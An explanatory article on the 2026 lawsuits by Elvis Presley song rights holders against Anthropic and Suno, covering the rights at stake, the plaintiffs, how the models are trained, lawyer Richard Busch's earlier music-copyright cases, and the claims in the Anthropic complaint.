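# Richard Busch and the Elvis Presley rights holders' lawsuits against Anthropic and Suno

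## What are the Elvis lawsuits, and which rights are at stake?

In the autumn of 2026, owners of rights in songs that Elvis Presley recorded filed two lawsuits against artificial intelligence companies in a US federal court. They sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over 274 songs. Two weeks later, a larger group sued Suno, whose service generates complete songs with vocals from typed requests, over a longer list of songs and over Presley's voice. Presley, who died in 1977, was one of the best-selling singers of the twentieth century, but he wrote very few of the songs he sang, and this determines much of the legal structure of both cases. Richard Busch, a lawyer known for music-copyright cases, represents the plaintiffs in both.

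The plaintiffs sued Anthropic on 23 October 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The case is *ABG EPE IP LLC et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 5:26-cv-12473, according to *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026), an entry on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The Suno suit followed in the same court on 6 November and covers 859 works, according to Jacqueline So's *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (2026). Hetzscholdt's *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (2026) gives its number as 3:26-cv-13398, but ChatGPT-6 wrote that analysis, so its details call for some caution. The 5 at the start of the Anthropic case number stands for the court's San Jose division, and the 3 at the start of the Suno number stands for San Francisco.

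No court has ruled on the merits of either suit, and the plaintiffs' claims about Anthropic's and Suno's conduct are still allegations. Anthropic had not answered the complaint by 28 October, according to PayAuthors. The lack of a formal answer in the first weeks means little, because federal rules give a defendant 21 days after formal delivery of the complaint, or 60 days if it agrees to do without formal delivery. Anthropic told the music magazine Pitchfork that it disputes the claims and will defend the case fully (Popular AI, 2026, *Elvis Presley's songs put Claude's training under legal scrutiny*). Suno said in a statement to the press that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs and that it screens the audio and lyrics that users upload (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

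### Three rights in one song

"Can't Help Falling in Love", which Presley sang in the 1961 film *Blue Hawaii*, is one of the songs listed in the Anthropic suit. Three rights apply to it, and different people hold them.

The composition is the song's words and music, regardless of who performs it. Hugo Peretti, Luigi Creatore and George David Weiss wrote this one, adapting the melody of "Plaisir d'amour", an eighteenth-century French song. Nobody owns the old tune any more, so the copyright covers the English words and whatever the three writers added to the music. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic suit say they own or control this composition and the other 273. One of the plaintiffs is a trust in Creatore's name. Co-written songs usually have several owners, each with a share that can pass to heirs or buyers.

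A sound recording is one fixed performance of a song, and it has its own copyright. RCA Victor released Presley's 1961 recording of "Can't Help Falling in Love", and RCA is now a Sony Music label. A singer who records the song today needs a licence for the composition but nothing from Sony, because a new performance doesn't copy any of the 1961 recording. PayAuthors does not list Sony among the plaintiffs in the Anthropic case. According to Hetzscholdt's account of the complaint against Suno, the copyright claim there also rests on compositions.

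The right of publicity is a state-law right, separate from copyright, to control the commercial use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice. In some states, including Tennessee, it continues after the person's death. Elvis Presley Enterprises claims exclusive control of Presley's right of publicity. Because the right protects his identity, it would apply even if someone used his voice to sell a song he never recorded. Musicians can also sue on this right alone. *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (Complete Music Update, 2026) describes a separate case in which a group of musicians accused Suno of exploiting their names and identities but made no copyright claim.

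The two Elvis suits differ largely in which of these rights they involve. As Popular AI points out, a chatbot that prints the words of "Can't Help Falling in Love" can infringe the composition without producing any sound. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic suit do not complain about Presley's voice. A music generator that performs the same song in a voice resembling Presley's may infringe both the composition and the right of publicity. It would not necessarily infringe the RCA recording, because US copyright law lets others imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself. This is one reason a claim over the voice is useful to the plaintiffs. Suno allegedly provides such voices to its users, so the plaintiffs invoke Tennessee's 2024 Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act (the ELVIS Act) as well as copyright.

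### Who is suing

Many reporters wrongly wrote that Presley's estate had sued. An estate is the property a dead person leaves, which an executor or trustee manages for the heirs, and nobody on the published list of plaintiffs in the Anthropic suit appears in that role for Presley. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic sued for allegedly stealing from The King* attributed the claims to "the Elvis Presley estate", and Henderson also called the plaintiffs in the Suno case the estate. Kreps (2026), in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, described the Anthropic suit as one of the first major cases in which an artist's estate had taken an AI company to court. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* was more exact with "owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley". In the German trade press, Schwarzkopp (2026),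 in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*, also came closer with "Verwalter", meaning administrators.

The Anthropic suit has seven plaintiffs. PayAuthors lists them as ABG EPE IP LLC, trusts of Luigi Creatore and of the Aberbach family, Jason Simeon Aberbach, and the publishers Abilene Music and Raleigh Music Publishing. Busch calls them "the Elvis Plaintiffs" in his filing. The name is also useful for the plaintiffs in either suit, though the two groups are not identical.

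ABG EPE IP LLC, the company named in the case title, is a subsidiary that holds Presley rights for Authentic Brands Group, a New York company that buys famous names and licenses them. Some coverage names the parent as plaintiff instead. "EPE" stands for Elvis Presley Enterprises, which the trustees of Presley's estate set up after his death to run his home, Graceland, and to license his name. Outside investors have owned most of that business since 2005, when his daughter and heir, Lisa Marie Presley, sold 85 percent of it to an entertainment company, keeping the house and a minority share. Authentic Brands Group bought the majority stake in 2013.

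The Aberbachs acquired their rights through music publishing. A music publisher owns or administers compositions, licenses them, and splits the income with the writers. Brothers Jean and Julian Aberbach ran the New York publisher Hill and Range. When RCA signed Presley in late 1955, they set up two firms jointly with him, Elvis Presley Music and Gladys Music, which was named after his mother. Because a Presley recording was so valuable to songwriters, those who wanted one generally had to place the song with one of these firms, and many also gave up part of their own royalties. The Aberbachs and Presley thus came to own compositions they had not written.

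For songs of that age, US law divides copyright into an original term and a renewal term, and rights in the renewal term can end up with different people. Those rights have already been the subject of a lawsuit over "Can't Help Falling in Love." In 1983 Peretti, his wife and his daughters signed over their interests in the song's renewal term to the Aberbach brothers, from whom Authentic Brands Group later derived its claim. Peretti died in 1986, before the renewal term began. His heirs later tried to take the rights back under a provision that lets authors' families cancel old transfers. In *Acuti v. Authentic Brands Group* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against them because the provision covers only transfers made by the author, and Peretti's death had left the renewal rights with his wife and daughters, so the transfer that counted was theirs.

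That dispute concerned one writer's share of one song. The plaintiffs in the AI cases have to prove ownership of every composition on which they want to recover. The cases involve hundreds of songs from the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, so the defendants will have many ownership histories to examine. Copyright Office registration certificates will help the plaintiffs, but a defendant can challenge the chain of transfers behind them.

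The Suno suit has more plaintiffs. Elvis Presley Enterprises leads the group and is the one claiming the rights in Presley's identity. ABG EPE IP, trusts, publishers and individuals join it. So also describes a separate set, the "Raleigh plaintiffs", with exclusive control of the rights to hundreds of songs. Because of them, the suit lists 859 works, three times as many as the Anthropic case, and not all are Elvis songs. Hetzscholdt gives Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again" as an example. A good part of any copyright award could therefore go to owners of songs that have no connection with Presley.

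### What Claude and Suno do

Claude is a chatbot that answers a user's questions and instructions with text, such as an explanation, a computer program, a letter or, on request, song lyrics. It runs on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a procedure for calculating with them.

Developers set the weights by training the model. They collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web and books, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage of this text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Further training on sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers turns it into an assistant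 that follows instructions but declines some of them.

When a passage recurs many times in the training data, as the words of a famous song do across lyrics websites, it can shape the model's weights so strongly that the model reproduces it almost word for word. Engineers call this memorisation. The weights still do not store the lyrics as a document that anyone could open and read. A lyric in Claude's output does not prove memorisation because, as Popular AI notes, the words might also have come from the user's prompt or from material the system retrieved while composing its answer.

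Suno generates audio files of songs, with instruments and a singing voice, from a user's description or lyrics. Developers of music models typically begin by compressing recordings into sequences of numerical codes, since raw audio is too bulky to handle directly. They pair the codes with text such as lyrics and genre labels. They then train the model much as they would a language model, by having it predict missing or upcoming codes, or by having it recover clean audio from a version with added noise. To make a new song, the model generates codes that fit the user's request, and a decoder converts them into sound. Every recording of a song also contains the composition, so a company that copies an audio file for training copies both, and a publisher that owns no recordings can still object.

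The law may treat training data, weights and output differently. A company makes copies when it collects training data, and it may keep them after training ends. Whether the weights themselves count as a copy of anything is contested, both technically and legally. The output is what users see, and a court can compare a lyric or melody in it with the original. In both suits, the plaintiffs allege wrongdoing involving all three. They also claim that the companies bypassed technical locks on the music or lyrics and removed credits and ownership notices.

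### The legal vocabulary

The main defence in such cases is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Anthropic has already argued fair use in another case brought by music companies. In April 2026 it asked a federal judge to find that training Claude was "transformative", meaning that it put the works to a new purpose, and compared the process to a person learning from reading (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*).

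A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving what the infringement cost. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because damages are counted per work, copying the same song a thousand times does not raise the maximum. At the maximum rate, the 274 songs in the Anthropic suit come to $41.1 million, the figure reported in headlines.

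A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and which laws it broke. They may plead some facts "on information and belief", meaning that they have no direct knowledge yet but expect to find proof later. The defendant then answers or moves to dismiss. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so defeating the motion is only a modest victory for the plaintiffs. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss their amended complaint in October 2025.

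The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let its witnesses answer questions under oath. This stage is likely to be decisive for the Elvis plaintiffs, because the company that trained a model holds the records of what went into it. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. Courts often decide fair use this way. Any remaining issues go to trial, usually before a jury, and the result may then be appealed. The parties can settle at any point.

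## Who is Richard Busch, and what did his earlier music cases decide?

Richard Busch is a Nashville litigator who mostly represents songwriters, producers and music publishers against larger companies. According to his biography at Adams & Reese, his current firm, he earned his law degree at Loyola University in New Orleans in 1990 and clerked for a federal judge in Louisiana. He then spent more than two decades at King & Ballow, another Nashville firm, where he led the entertainment and intellectual property practice. Adams & Reese (2026) announced on 2 June 2026 that he had joined, less than five months before he filed the Elvis suit against Anthropic.

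Busch had cases pending when he joined the law firm Adams & Reese. Music Business Worldwide's *‘Blurred Lines’ copyright lawyer Richard Busch joins law firm Adams & Reese* reports that he represents the rap duo Salt-N-Pepa, who want their early recordings back from Universal Music. A judge dismissed their suit in January 2026, and they appealed. He also represents the estate of the keyboardist Bernie Worrell, which claims part-ownership of recordings from the funk musician George Clinton. An appeals court revived that claim in May. In August he sued Suno and Anthropic for another song owner, Round Hill Music, according to Music Week's *Round Hill Music sues Suno and Anthropic in the US*, and he has also brought AI cases for Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style.

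Busch has also won cases outside music, including a $5.8 million arbitration award for the fitness personality Jillian Michaels and a $23 million jury verdict in a 2024 fraud case, according to his firm's biography. The biography lists his wins, but several were later reduced on appeal or lost influence when other courts disagreed. In one of the most important cases, Busch argued successfully against a rule he had helped establish earlier.

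### Two seconds of guitar

Sampling means copying sounds from an existing recording into a new one. In May 2001 Bridgeport Music, which owned many of George Clinton's compositions, and three related companies sued about 800 defendants over samples in rap records. The trial judge split their complaint into 476 cases. One concerned "100 Miles and Runnin'", a rap track on the soundtrack of the 1998 film *I Got the Hook Up*. The track's makers took two seconds of a guitar solo from Clinton's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", lowered the pitch, looped the result to fill 16 beats and used it in five places.

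The trial judge ruled for the film company. He found that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source, so the copying was *de minimis*, or legally too slight to count. Busch argued the appeal for Bridgeport and for Westbound Records, which claimed to own the recording. The Sixth Circuit judges reversed the ruling on the recording in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005). They agreed that the film company would have won under the usual test, but held that the test does not apply when someone samples a recording.

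The judges began with the Copyright Act, which permits imitating a recording if the new one "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". From the word "entirely" they inferred that the permission doesn't cover a new recording with any copied sound in it. They also gave practical reasons for their rule, "Get a license or do not sample." It is clear and therefore easy to enforce. A musician who finds a licence too expensive can play the riff again in the studio, which should keep the price down. And nobody samples by accident, whereas a composer may reuse a half-remembered tune without knowing it.

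But the judges also upheld an order that Busch's other clients, Bridgeport and two of its sister companies, pay $41,813.30 towards the film company's legal costs. Bridgeport had signed a release in 1998 that covered the film's use of the composition, and the sister companies conceded that they owned no rights in the song. The court thought deterrence especially relevant because the plaintiffs had brought hundreds of parallel claims in the same manner. The Elvis plaintiffs, who have sued over hundreds of works at once, run some risk of a similar order if the ownership records for individual songs turn out to be poor.

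Scholars criticized the sampling rule. Charles Cronin, writing for a collection of music-copyright cases, questioned whether a recording copyright should give its owner "an absolute monopoly on one way of producing certain sounds". More damaging criticism came from another appeals court, in a case that Busch argued.

The owner of a dance track called "Love Break" sued Madonna, the producer Shep Pettibone and several companies over her 1990 hit "Vogue". It alleged that Pettibone had copied a horn chord lasting 0.23 seconds, changed its key and added effects. The Ninth Circuit's *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016) lists Busch among the lawyers who argued for the defendants. Another law firm wrote on Mondaq (2016) that it represented Madonna and the Warner companies, so Busch's client was probably Pettibone. That client needed the opposite rule from the one Busch's client had needed in the 2005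 case.

The defendants won by two votes to one. The majority held that trivial copying of a recording, as of any other work, is not infringement, and that an average audience would not recognise the horns. The plaintiff's expert had misidentified which horn sounds Pettibone supposedly took. The majority also found a logical error in the 2005 decision. Under the statute, rights do not extend to recordings made entirely of new sounds, but it does not follow that they extend to every other recording. Similarly, "if it has rained, the grass is not dry" does not prove that the grass is dry whenever it has not rained. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless cancelled the defendants' award of legal fees and sent the question back, because the plaintiff had acted reasonably in relying on the 2005 decision, which came from the only appeals court to have considered the issue.

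The two courts still disagree. The Supreme Court had not settled the matter as of 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*, a specialist's commentary. Both Elvis suits are in California, where the 2016 decision binds trial judges. But the disagreement matters less in these suits because it is about recordings, and their copyright claims are about compositions. Trivial copying of a composition is lawful under either court's approach.

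Busch's 2009 win in *Bridgeport Music v. UMG Recordings* is closer to the present disputes. The case concerned the composition, so Lawdragon's (2012) description of it as a ruling on "the sampling of a single word" is slightly misleading. The R&B group Public Announcement reused several features of Clinton's "Atomic Dog", including the refrain "Bow wow wow, yippie yo, yippie yea", the word "dog" as musical punctuation, and the sound of rhythmic panting. A jury awarded $88,980, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the verdict. Reusing a few ordinary words can therefore infringe if the borrower uses them in the same distinctive way.

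The firm's biography also lists a verdict against Bad Boy Records over a sample. In 2007, the Sixth Circuit upheld the infringement finding but held that the $3.5 million in punitive damages was unconstitutionally high.

### Eminem's downloads

*F.B.T. Productions v. Aftermath Records* was about a contract between the record label Aftermath and F.B.T., the Detroit production company that discovered Eminem. F.B.T. had a share in the royalties from his recordings, and the contract set two rates. The label paid between 12 and 20 percent of the price for records sold through normal shops, and half of what it received for recordings it licensed to others. The contract dated from 1998, before Apple opened its download store, and the label treated each download as a sale.

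A jury sided with the label in 2009, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2010, holding that the contract was clear enough for judges to apply without a jury. Aftermath kept ownership of the recordings, let Apple copy them on certain conditions and collected payment as Apple sold downloads. That arrangement is a licence in ordinary legal usage, so F.B.T. was entitled to half.

Silicon Flatirons' *Richard S. Busch*, a biographical note, says that the decision led to many class actions. Other artists had similar clauses and wanted the higher rate. Universal, Aftermath's parent, said the ruling concerned the wording of one agreement. That was true, but many older contracts had similar wording. The parties settled in 2012, before a trial on how much the label owed.

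### "Blurred Lines"

Marvin Gaye recorded "Got to Give It Up" in 1976, and it reached number one in the United States the following year. In June 2012 Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams wrote "Blurred Lines", and the rapper Clifford Harris, known as T.I., added a verse seven months later. It was the best-selling single in the world in 2013. Three of Gaye's children, who had inherited his compositions, complained that it copied their father's song. When negotiations failed, Thicke, Williams and Harris sued first for a declaration that they had not infringed. The Gayes, with Busch as their lawyer, counterclaimed.

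The Gayes had a problem proving their case. Compositions from before 1978 come under the Copyright Act of 1909, which did not protect recordings. To register the song, its publisher had sent the Copyright Office six pages of handwritten sheet music, known as the deposit copy. Gaye could not read music fluently, and someone else, now unknown, had transcribed the song from his recording. The trial judge ruled that the Gayes' copyright covered only these six pages.

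The jury therefore never heard Gaye's record. The trial left out features found only on the recording, such as the cowbell and party noises, though they contribute a good deal to the resemblance listeners notice. Jurors heard edited clips and new renditions, limited to what the expert witnesses believed the sheet music contained.

Without direct proof of copying, the Gayes had to prove that the defendants had access to the earlier work and that the two works were "substantially similar". Access was easy to show because Thicke and Williams both acknowledged that Gaye had inspired them. To prove similarity, a plaintiff in the western states must pass two tests. In the extrinsic test, experts compare the elements of each work that copyright protects, leaving out ideas and commonplace elements. In the intrinsic test, jurors decide whether an ordinary person would find the total concept and feel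 of the works similar.

Judith Finell, a musicologist who testified for the Gayes, described a "constellation" of eight similarities, including a "signature phrase", the hooks, the bass, the keyboard parts and a four-note backing vocal that she called "Theme X". She said nearly every bar of "Blurred Lines" contained something similar to Gaye's song. Ingrid Monson, a Harvard professor, played the jury "mash-ups" that put Gaye's vocals over the accompaniment of "Blurred Lines", and vice versa, to show that the harmonies and melodies fitted together. Sandy Wilbur, testifying for Thicke and Williams, found no substantial similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, structure or lyrics.

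Much of the argument concerned what was on the six pages. During four hours of cross-examination, Finell conceded that the notes of "Theme X" did not appear there, although she thought the sheet music implied them. The bass melody she had presented also differed from the written one. But Wilbur admitted that her own rendition for the jury also departed from the page, because sheet music of this kind is a simplified guide that musicians have to interpret.

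On 10 March 2015 the jury found that Thicke, Williams and Williams's publishing company had infringed, and that Harris and the record companies had not. The judge then reduced two parts of the award.

| | Jury, March 2015 | Judgment, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | $4,000,000.00 | $3,188,527.50 |
| Thicke's profits | $1,768,191.88 | $1,768,191.88 |
| Profits of Williams and his company | $1,610,455.31 | $357,630.96 |
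| Total | $7,378,647.19 | $5,314,350.34 |

The actual damages were what the Gayes might have charged for a licence. An expert who negotiates such deals testified that Thicke and Williams would have had to give up half of the new song's publishing income if they had asked before its release, and 75 to 100 percent afterwards. The jury chose half. The later reduction corrected a mistake by the judge, who had told the jurors that the publishing income was $8 million when both sides had agreed on $6,377,055. He refused to ban the song, but gave the Gayes half of its future songwriting and publishing income. They received far more than they could have from statutory damages for a single song.

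#### The appeal and Judge Nguyen's dissent

The Ninth Circuit let Busch's clients keep most of this in *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018), again by two votes to one. The jury had found in favour of Harris and the record companies, but the trial judge overrode it and held them liable. The appeals court restored the jury's verdict. The final judgment in December 2018 was just under $5 million, plus the continuing royalty.

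The majority's reasons were largely procedural. An appeals court cannot normally review, after a full trial, whether the case should have reached the jury. Thicke's lawyers could have kept the question open by asking the trial judge, before the jury retired, to rule that the Gayes' evidence was legally insufficient, but they didn't. The appeals judges could therefore ask only whether there was "an absolute absence of evidence" for the verdict, and two musicologists had testified at length. The majority did help copyright owners on one point of substance. It rejected the argument that a song has only "thin" protection, under which only a virtually identical copy would infringe. It held that substantial similarity is enough because composers have many elements to choose from.

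Jacqueline Nguyen, the dissenting judge, thought the songs were not similar in any way that the law protects, and compared their notes to show why. The "signature phrase" has ten notes in one song and twelve in the other, and no two corresponding notes share pitch, rhythm and position. Four notes of Gaye's hook also appear in the title song of *Dreamgirls*. "Theme X", as written in the deposit copy, has the pitches and rhythm of "Happy Birthday to You". "Blurred Lines" uses only two chords, and the deposit copy contains neither. Nguyen also rejected Finell's "constellations" of similarities. The songs do share a groove, but everyone in the case agreed that anyone is free to use a groove.

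Nguyen argued that her colleagues' decision to affirm the verdict let the Gayes "copyright a musical style". She warned that the ruling could hurt the Gayes too, since Gaye's own songs might now infringe earlier famous songs. She also thought the trial was one-sided, because the judge allowed the Gayes' mash-ups but excluded a video of a comedy group singing dozens of hits over the same four chords. Thicke and Williams had wanted to use the video to show that songs often fit together harmonically.

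The majority called these fears "unfounded hyperbole" and said the ruling gives nobody ownership of a style or groove. They said Nguyen was acting as an expert witness and a juror, weighing testimony that the jury had already weighed, and that judges without musical training could hardly be expected to repeat her analysis in every case. They suggested that lawyers should read the decision mainly as a warning to make the right motions at trial.

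Both sides have a point. Nguyen's comparison of the notes is detailed, and the majority never refuted it, saying instead that it had no power to make the comparison. The decision therefore settled less law than its reputation suggests. Its practical effect was wider, because songwriters and their insurers could see that a jury might award millions over a general resemblance. The law firm Haynes Boone's *The Blurred Line between Inspiration and Infringement* (2018) noted at the time that the court had largely avoided the doctrinal questions but that the case was likely to influence music litigation anyway.

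### What the Led Zeppelin case changed

Two years later the same appeals court, this time with eleven judges, addressed some of the questions it had left open. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a trustee for the songwriter Randy Wolfe claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied the opening of Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". The court upheld a jury verdict for Led Zeppelin.

In *Skidmore*, the judges held that the deposit copy sets the limits of the copyright in an unpublished song registered under the 1909 act. In the "Blurred Lines" appeal, the Gayes had wanted the studio recording to count if there were a new trial. The court had not needed to decide that question, and *Skidmore* ruled out the argument for such songs. The federal appeals court in New York adopted the same limit in 2024, in a case over Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud".

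*Skidmore* also abolished the "inverse ratio rule", which let a plaintiff with strong proof of access succeed with weaker proof of similarity. The rule had favoured owners of famous songs, because access to a famous song is easier to prove. In the "Blurred Lines" case, the majority relied on the rule in its first opinion, in March 2018, but removed every reference to it from the amended opinion in July.

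The eleven judges were also stricter about claims that rest on a combination of ordinary elements. The plaintiff has to explain how the earlier composer selected and arranged the elements in an original way, and show that the later one took that arrangement, not just list features the two songs share. This part of *Skidmore* might have troubled the Gayes. Their trial had already kept to the deposit copy, but a "constellation" of features scattered over different places in two songs sounds a lot like a list.

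Katy Perry benefited from the stricter approach. In 2019 a jury awarded $2.8 million to the writers of a Christian rap song over an eight-note pattern in her hit "Dark Horse". The trial judge threw out the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022 that the pattern was made up of commonplace elements. The judges could overrule the jury because Perry's lawyers had made the motions that Thicke's lawyers had neglected to make.

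Presley made all his recordings before 1978, so the songs in the Elvis suits come from the period of the 1909 act, and their owners will probably have to prove what the written versions contain. This should be simple in a dispute over lyrics alone, because the words are normally on the page, but it could be harder with music. A backing vocal or guitar figure that listeners associate with an Elvis hit may come from the recording session, and the owners of the composition cannot assume they own it.

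### Eminem's publisher loses to Spotify

Busch's most serious recent defeat came in a case with strong facts. Eight Mile Style sued Spotify in Nashville in 2019 for streaming Eminem's songs, including "Lose Yourself", without the mechanical licences that a service needs to reproduce compositions. MSK's *Eight Mile Style v. Spotify* (2024) puts the catalogue at 242 compositions. The maximum statutory damages for that many works would have been $36.3 million.

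In August 2024 Judge Aleta Trauger agreed that Spotify had not obtained the licences before it offered the songs, but she ruled for Spotify on the ground of equitable estoppel. This doctrine stops a party from enforcing a right after its conduct has led the other side to believe that it would not. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Spotify USA Inc* (2024), Kobalt, a company that administered Eight Mile Style's catalogue, had registered the songs in 2009 with the Harry Fox Agency, which handles such licences.

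The judge concluded that the publisher either knew of the infringement or suspected it and preferred not to look. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Defeats Eminem Publisher’s Copyright Infringement Claims* (2024) reports that she called this a "strategic choice" to manufacture damages. She also called Spotify's management of song royalties "seriously flawed", according to Complete Music Update's *Eight Mile Style’s rights had “fallen into confusion” says judge* (2024), but thought the publisher should have done more to sort things out before suing.

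She also held that Kobalt had to cover Spotify's legal fees. Kobalt asked for permission to appeal early, but the Sixth Circuit refused in February 2025 because the question was premature, according to MLex's *US Sixth Circuit* (2025). The publisher and Spotify then ended the dispute themselves and told both courts they were dropping it, according to Varona's *Eminem's Publisher, Spotify Sort Out Copyright Dispute* (2025). That brief account gives no terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Eight Mile Style received anything.

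An AI company might try the same defence against a song owner that knew of the copying and waited to sue. Delay alone would not be enough, because the company would have to show that the owner's words or silence misled it and that it relied on them. That is more plausible between a publisher and a streaming service that exchange royalty statements every few months than between parties who have never dealt with each other.

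### From songs to AI output

The clearest link between Busch's old cases and the new ones is the claim that a copy need not be word for word. Kreps pointed out that the suit against Anthropic resembles the "Blurred Lines" case because the plaintiffs argue that the company makes "unlicensed derivative works". A derivative work, such as a translation, an arrangement or a film of a novel, is a new work based on an existing one, and the owner of the original has the exclusive right to authorise it. The plaintiffs allege that Claude, when asked to remake songs for a modern audience, reworded the lyrics but kept the structure and the hooks. If a court has to judge such output, it will face much the same questions about similarity as the "Blurred Lines" jury did in 2015.

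Some of the answers from that case favour the plaintiffs. Infringement does not require intent. The jury instructions allowed a finding against Thicke and Williams even if they had copied subconsciously, and the appeals court approved those instructions. An AI developer therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that nobody meant the model to reproduce a song, although it can still dispute whether the company or the user made the copy. Access should also be easier to prove than it usually is between songwriters, if the company's records show that the song was in its training data.

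Since *Skidmore*, though, strong evidence of access no longer makes up for weak similarity. If discovery produced a file proving that a developer trained its model on "All Shook Up", it would matter a great deal for the claim that the developer copied the song in training. It would do little for a claim over a particular output with new words and a new tune, because the output still has to resemble protected parts of the original. Under the "Vogue" decision, even proven copying is lawful if the average audience would not recognise what the copier took. A user who requests a rockabilly song about heartbreak is asking for a style, and the majority and Nguyen agreed that nobody can own a style.

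His record is much less helpful on fair use. The "Blurred Lines" appeal was decided on similarity and trial procedure, F.B.T.'s case on a contract, and Eight Mile Style's on licences and estoppel. In the 2005 sampling case, the appeals court left fair use for the trial judge to consider. The exception is the "Atomic Dog" case, where Universal argued that the borrowing was a tribute to Clinton. The jury rejected that fair use defence. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the new song was transformative but let the verdict stand, partly because unpaid borrowing of this kind could deprive Bridgeport of licensing income.

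## What does the suit against Anthropic allege, and what does its evidence show?

PayAuthors lists the three claims in the Elvis plaintiffs' 28-page complaint against Anthropic. Count I, the main claim, alleges direct copyright infringement, meaning that Anthropic itself copied the 274 compositions. Count II alleges that Anthropic got past logins, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and similar barriers on licensed lyrics and streaming sites. Count III alleges that it removed copyright-management information, such as titles, credits and ownership notices.

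The plaintiffs ask for up to $41.1 million on Count I. Law360 put the total at nearly $50 million, probably because the other two counts carry their own damages. They also want an injunction, their costs and an accounting of the relevant training materials. According to Popular AI, they ask the court to impound or destroy copies they consider unauthorised, potentially including material in datasets and the infrastructure behind the models.

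That last request could matter more to Anthropic than the money. When Busch sued Anthropic for the publisher Round Hill Music in August 2026, he asked for the destruction of copies in "model weights" among other places, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. A company that had to destroy its weights would lose its product. Anthropic can afford $41.1 million, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. But the Copyright Act permits judges to order destruction without requiring them to. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025 required it to destroy pirated book files but not its models. The act also covers "articles by means of which" someone can make infringing copies, so the plaintiffs might seek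 the same remedy even if a court decides that the weights are not copies.

### From a lyrics website to Claude

The plaintiffs cannot inspect Anthropic's systems, so they have to trace the lyrics from outside, starting with text on the open web. They allege that lyrics reached Anthropic through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages dating back to 2008, and through The Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, compiled The Pile in 2020 for training language models. One of its 22 parts is a set of YouTube subtitles, which the plaintiffs say includes some of their songs. In 2024, Annie Gilbertson and Alex Reisner examined the set for the news site Proof News and counted subtitles from 173,536 videos. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to them that the company had used The Pile in training Claude.

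Anyone can check part of this, because Common Crawl publishes an index showing whether a given lyrics page was in a given archive, and copies of The Pile still circulate. In June 2026 *The Atlantic* published searchable music datasets, which Round Hill cites in its own complaint against Anthropic.

But developers remove duplicates, spam and broken pages from the data they download before training a model on it, and a cleaning rule can take out lyrics by accident. When Google's engineers made the C4 dataset from Common Crawl in 2019, for example, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which lines of lyrics usually lack. The plaintiffs would need Anthropic's preprocessing records and snapshots of its cleaned datasets to find out whether it used a rule like that.

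Anthropic's own statements in an earlier case are better evidence. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics in 2023, and it told the court that it had trained Claude on their lyrics along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic added that it had needed to collect essentially all publicly available text to build a general-purpose model, and that it had gathered lyrics only as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

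These statements concern other publishers' songs, but a company that says it needed nearly everything will find it hard to argue that it missed "All Shook Up", whose lyrics are widely available online. The inference is weaker for the many Presley film and album tracks that few people look up. As Popular AI points out, the list of 274 songs establishes which copyrights the plaintiffs assert, not that Anthropic trained on each song. The plaintiffs need proof for every title because courts award statutory damages per work.

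### Pirated songbooks and the "central library"

The plaintiffs also allege that Anthropic took lyrics from pirated books that it torrented from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers millions of books without permission. (Torrenting means downloading a file in pieces from other users' computers.) They cite rulings and Anthropic's own filings in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors' case, so the downloading is well documented. The connection to Presley is much less well documented. In August 2025 the Concord publishers told the court that LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). A Presley songbook could easily be among them, and a list of the files Anthropic downloaded would show whether it took one.

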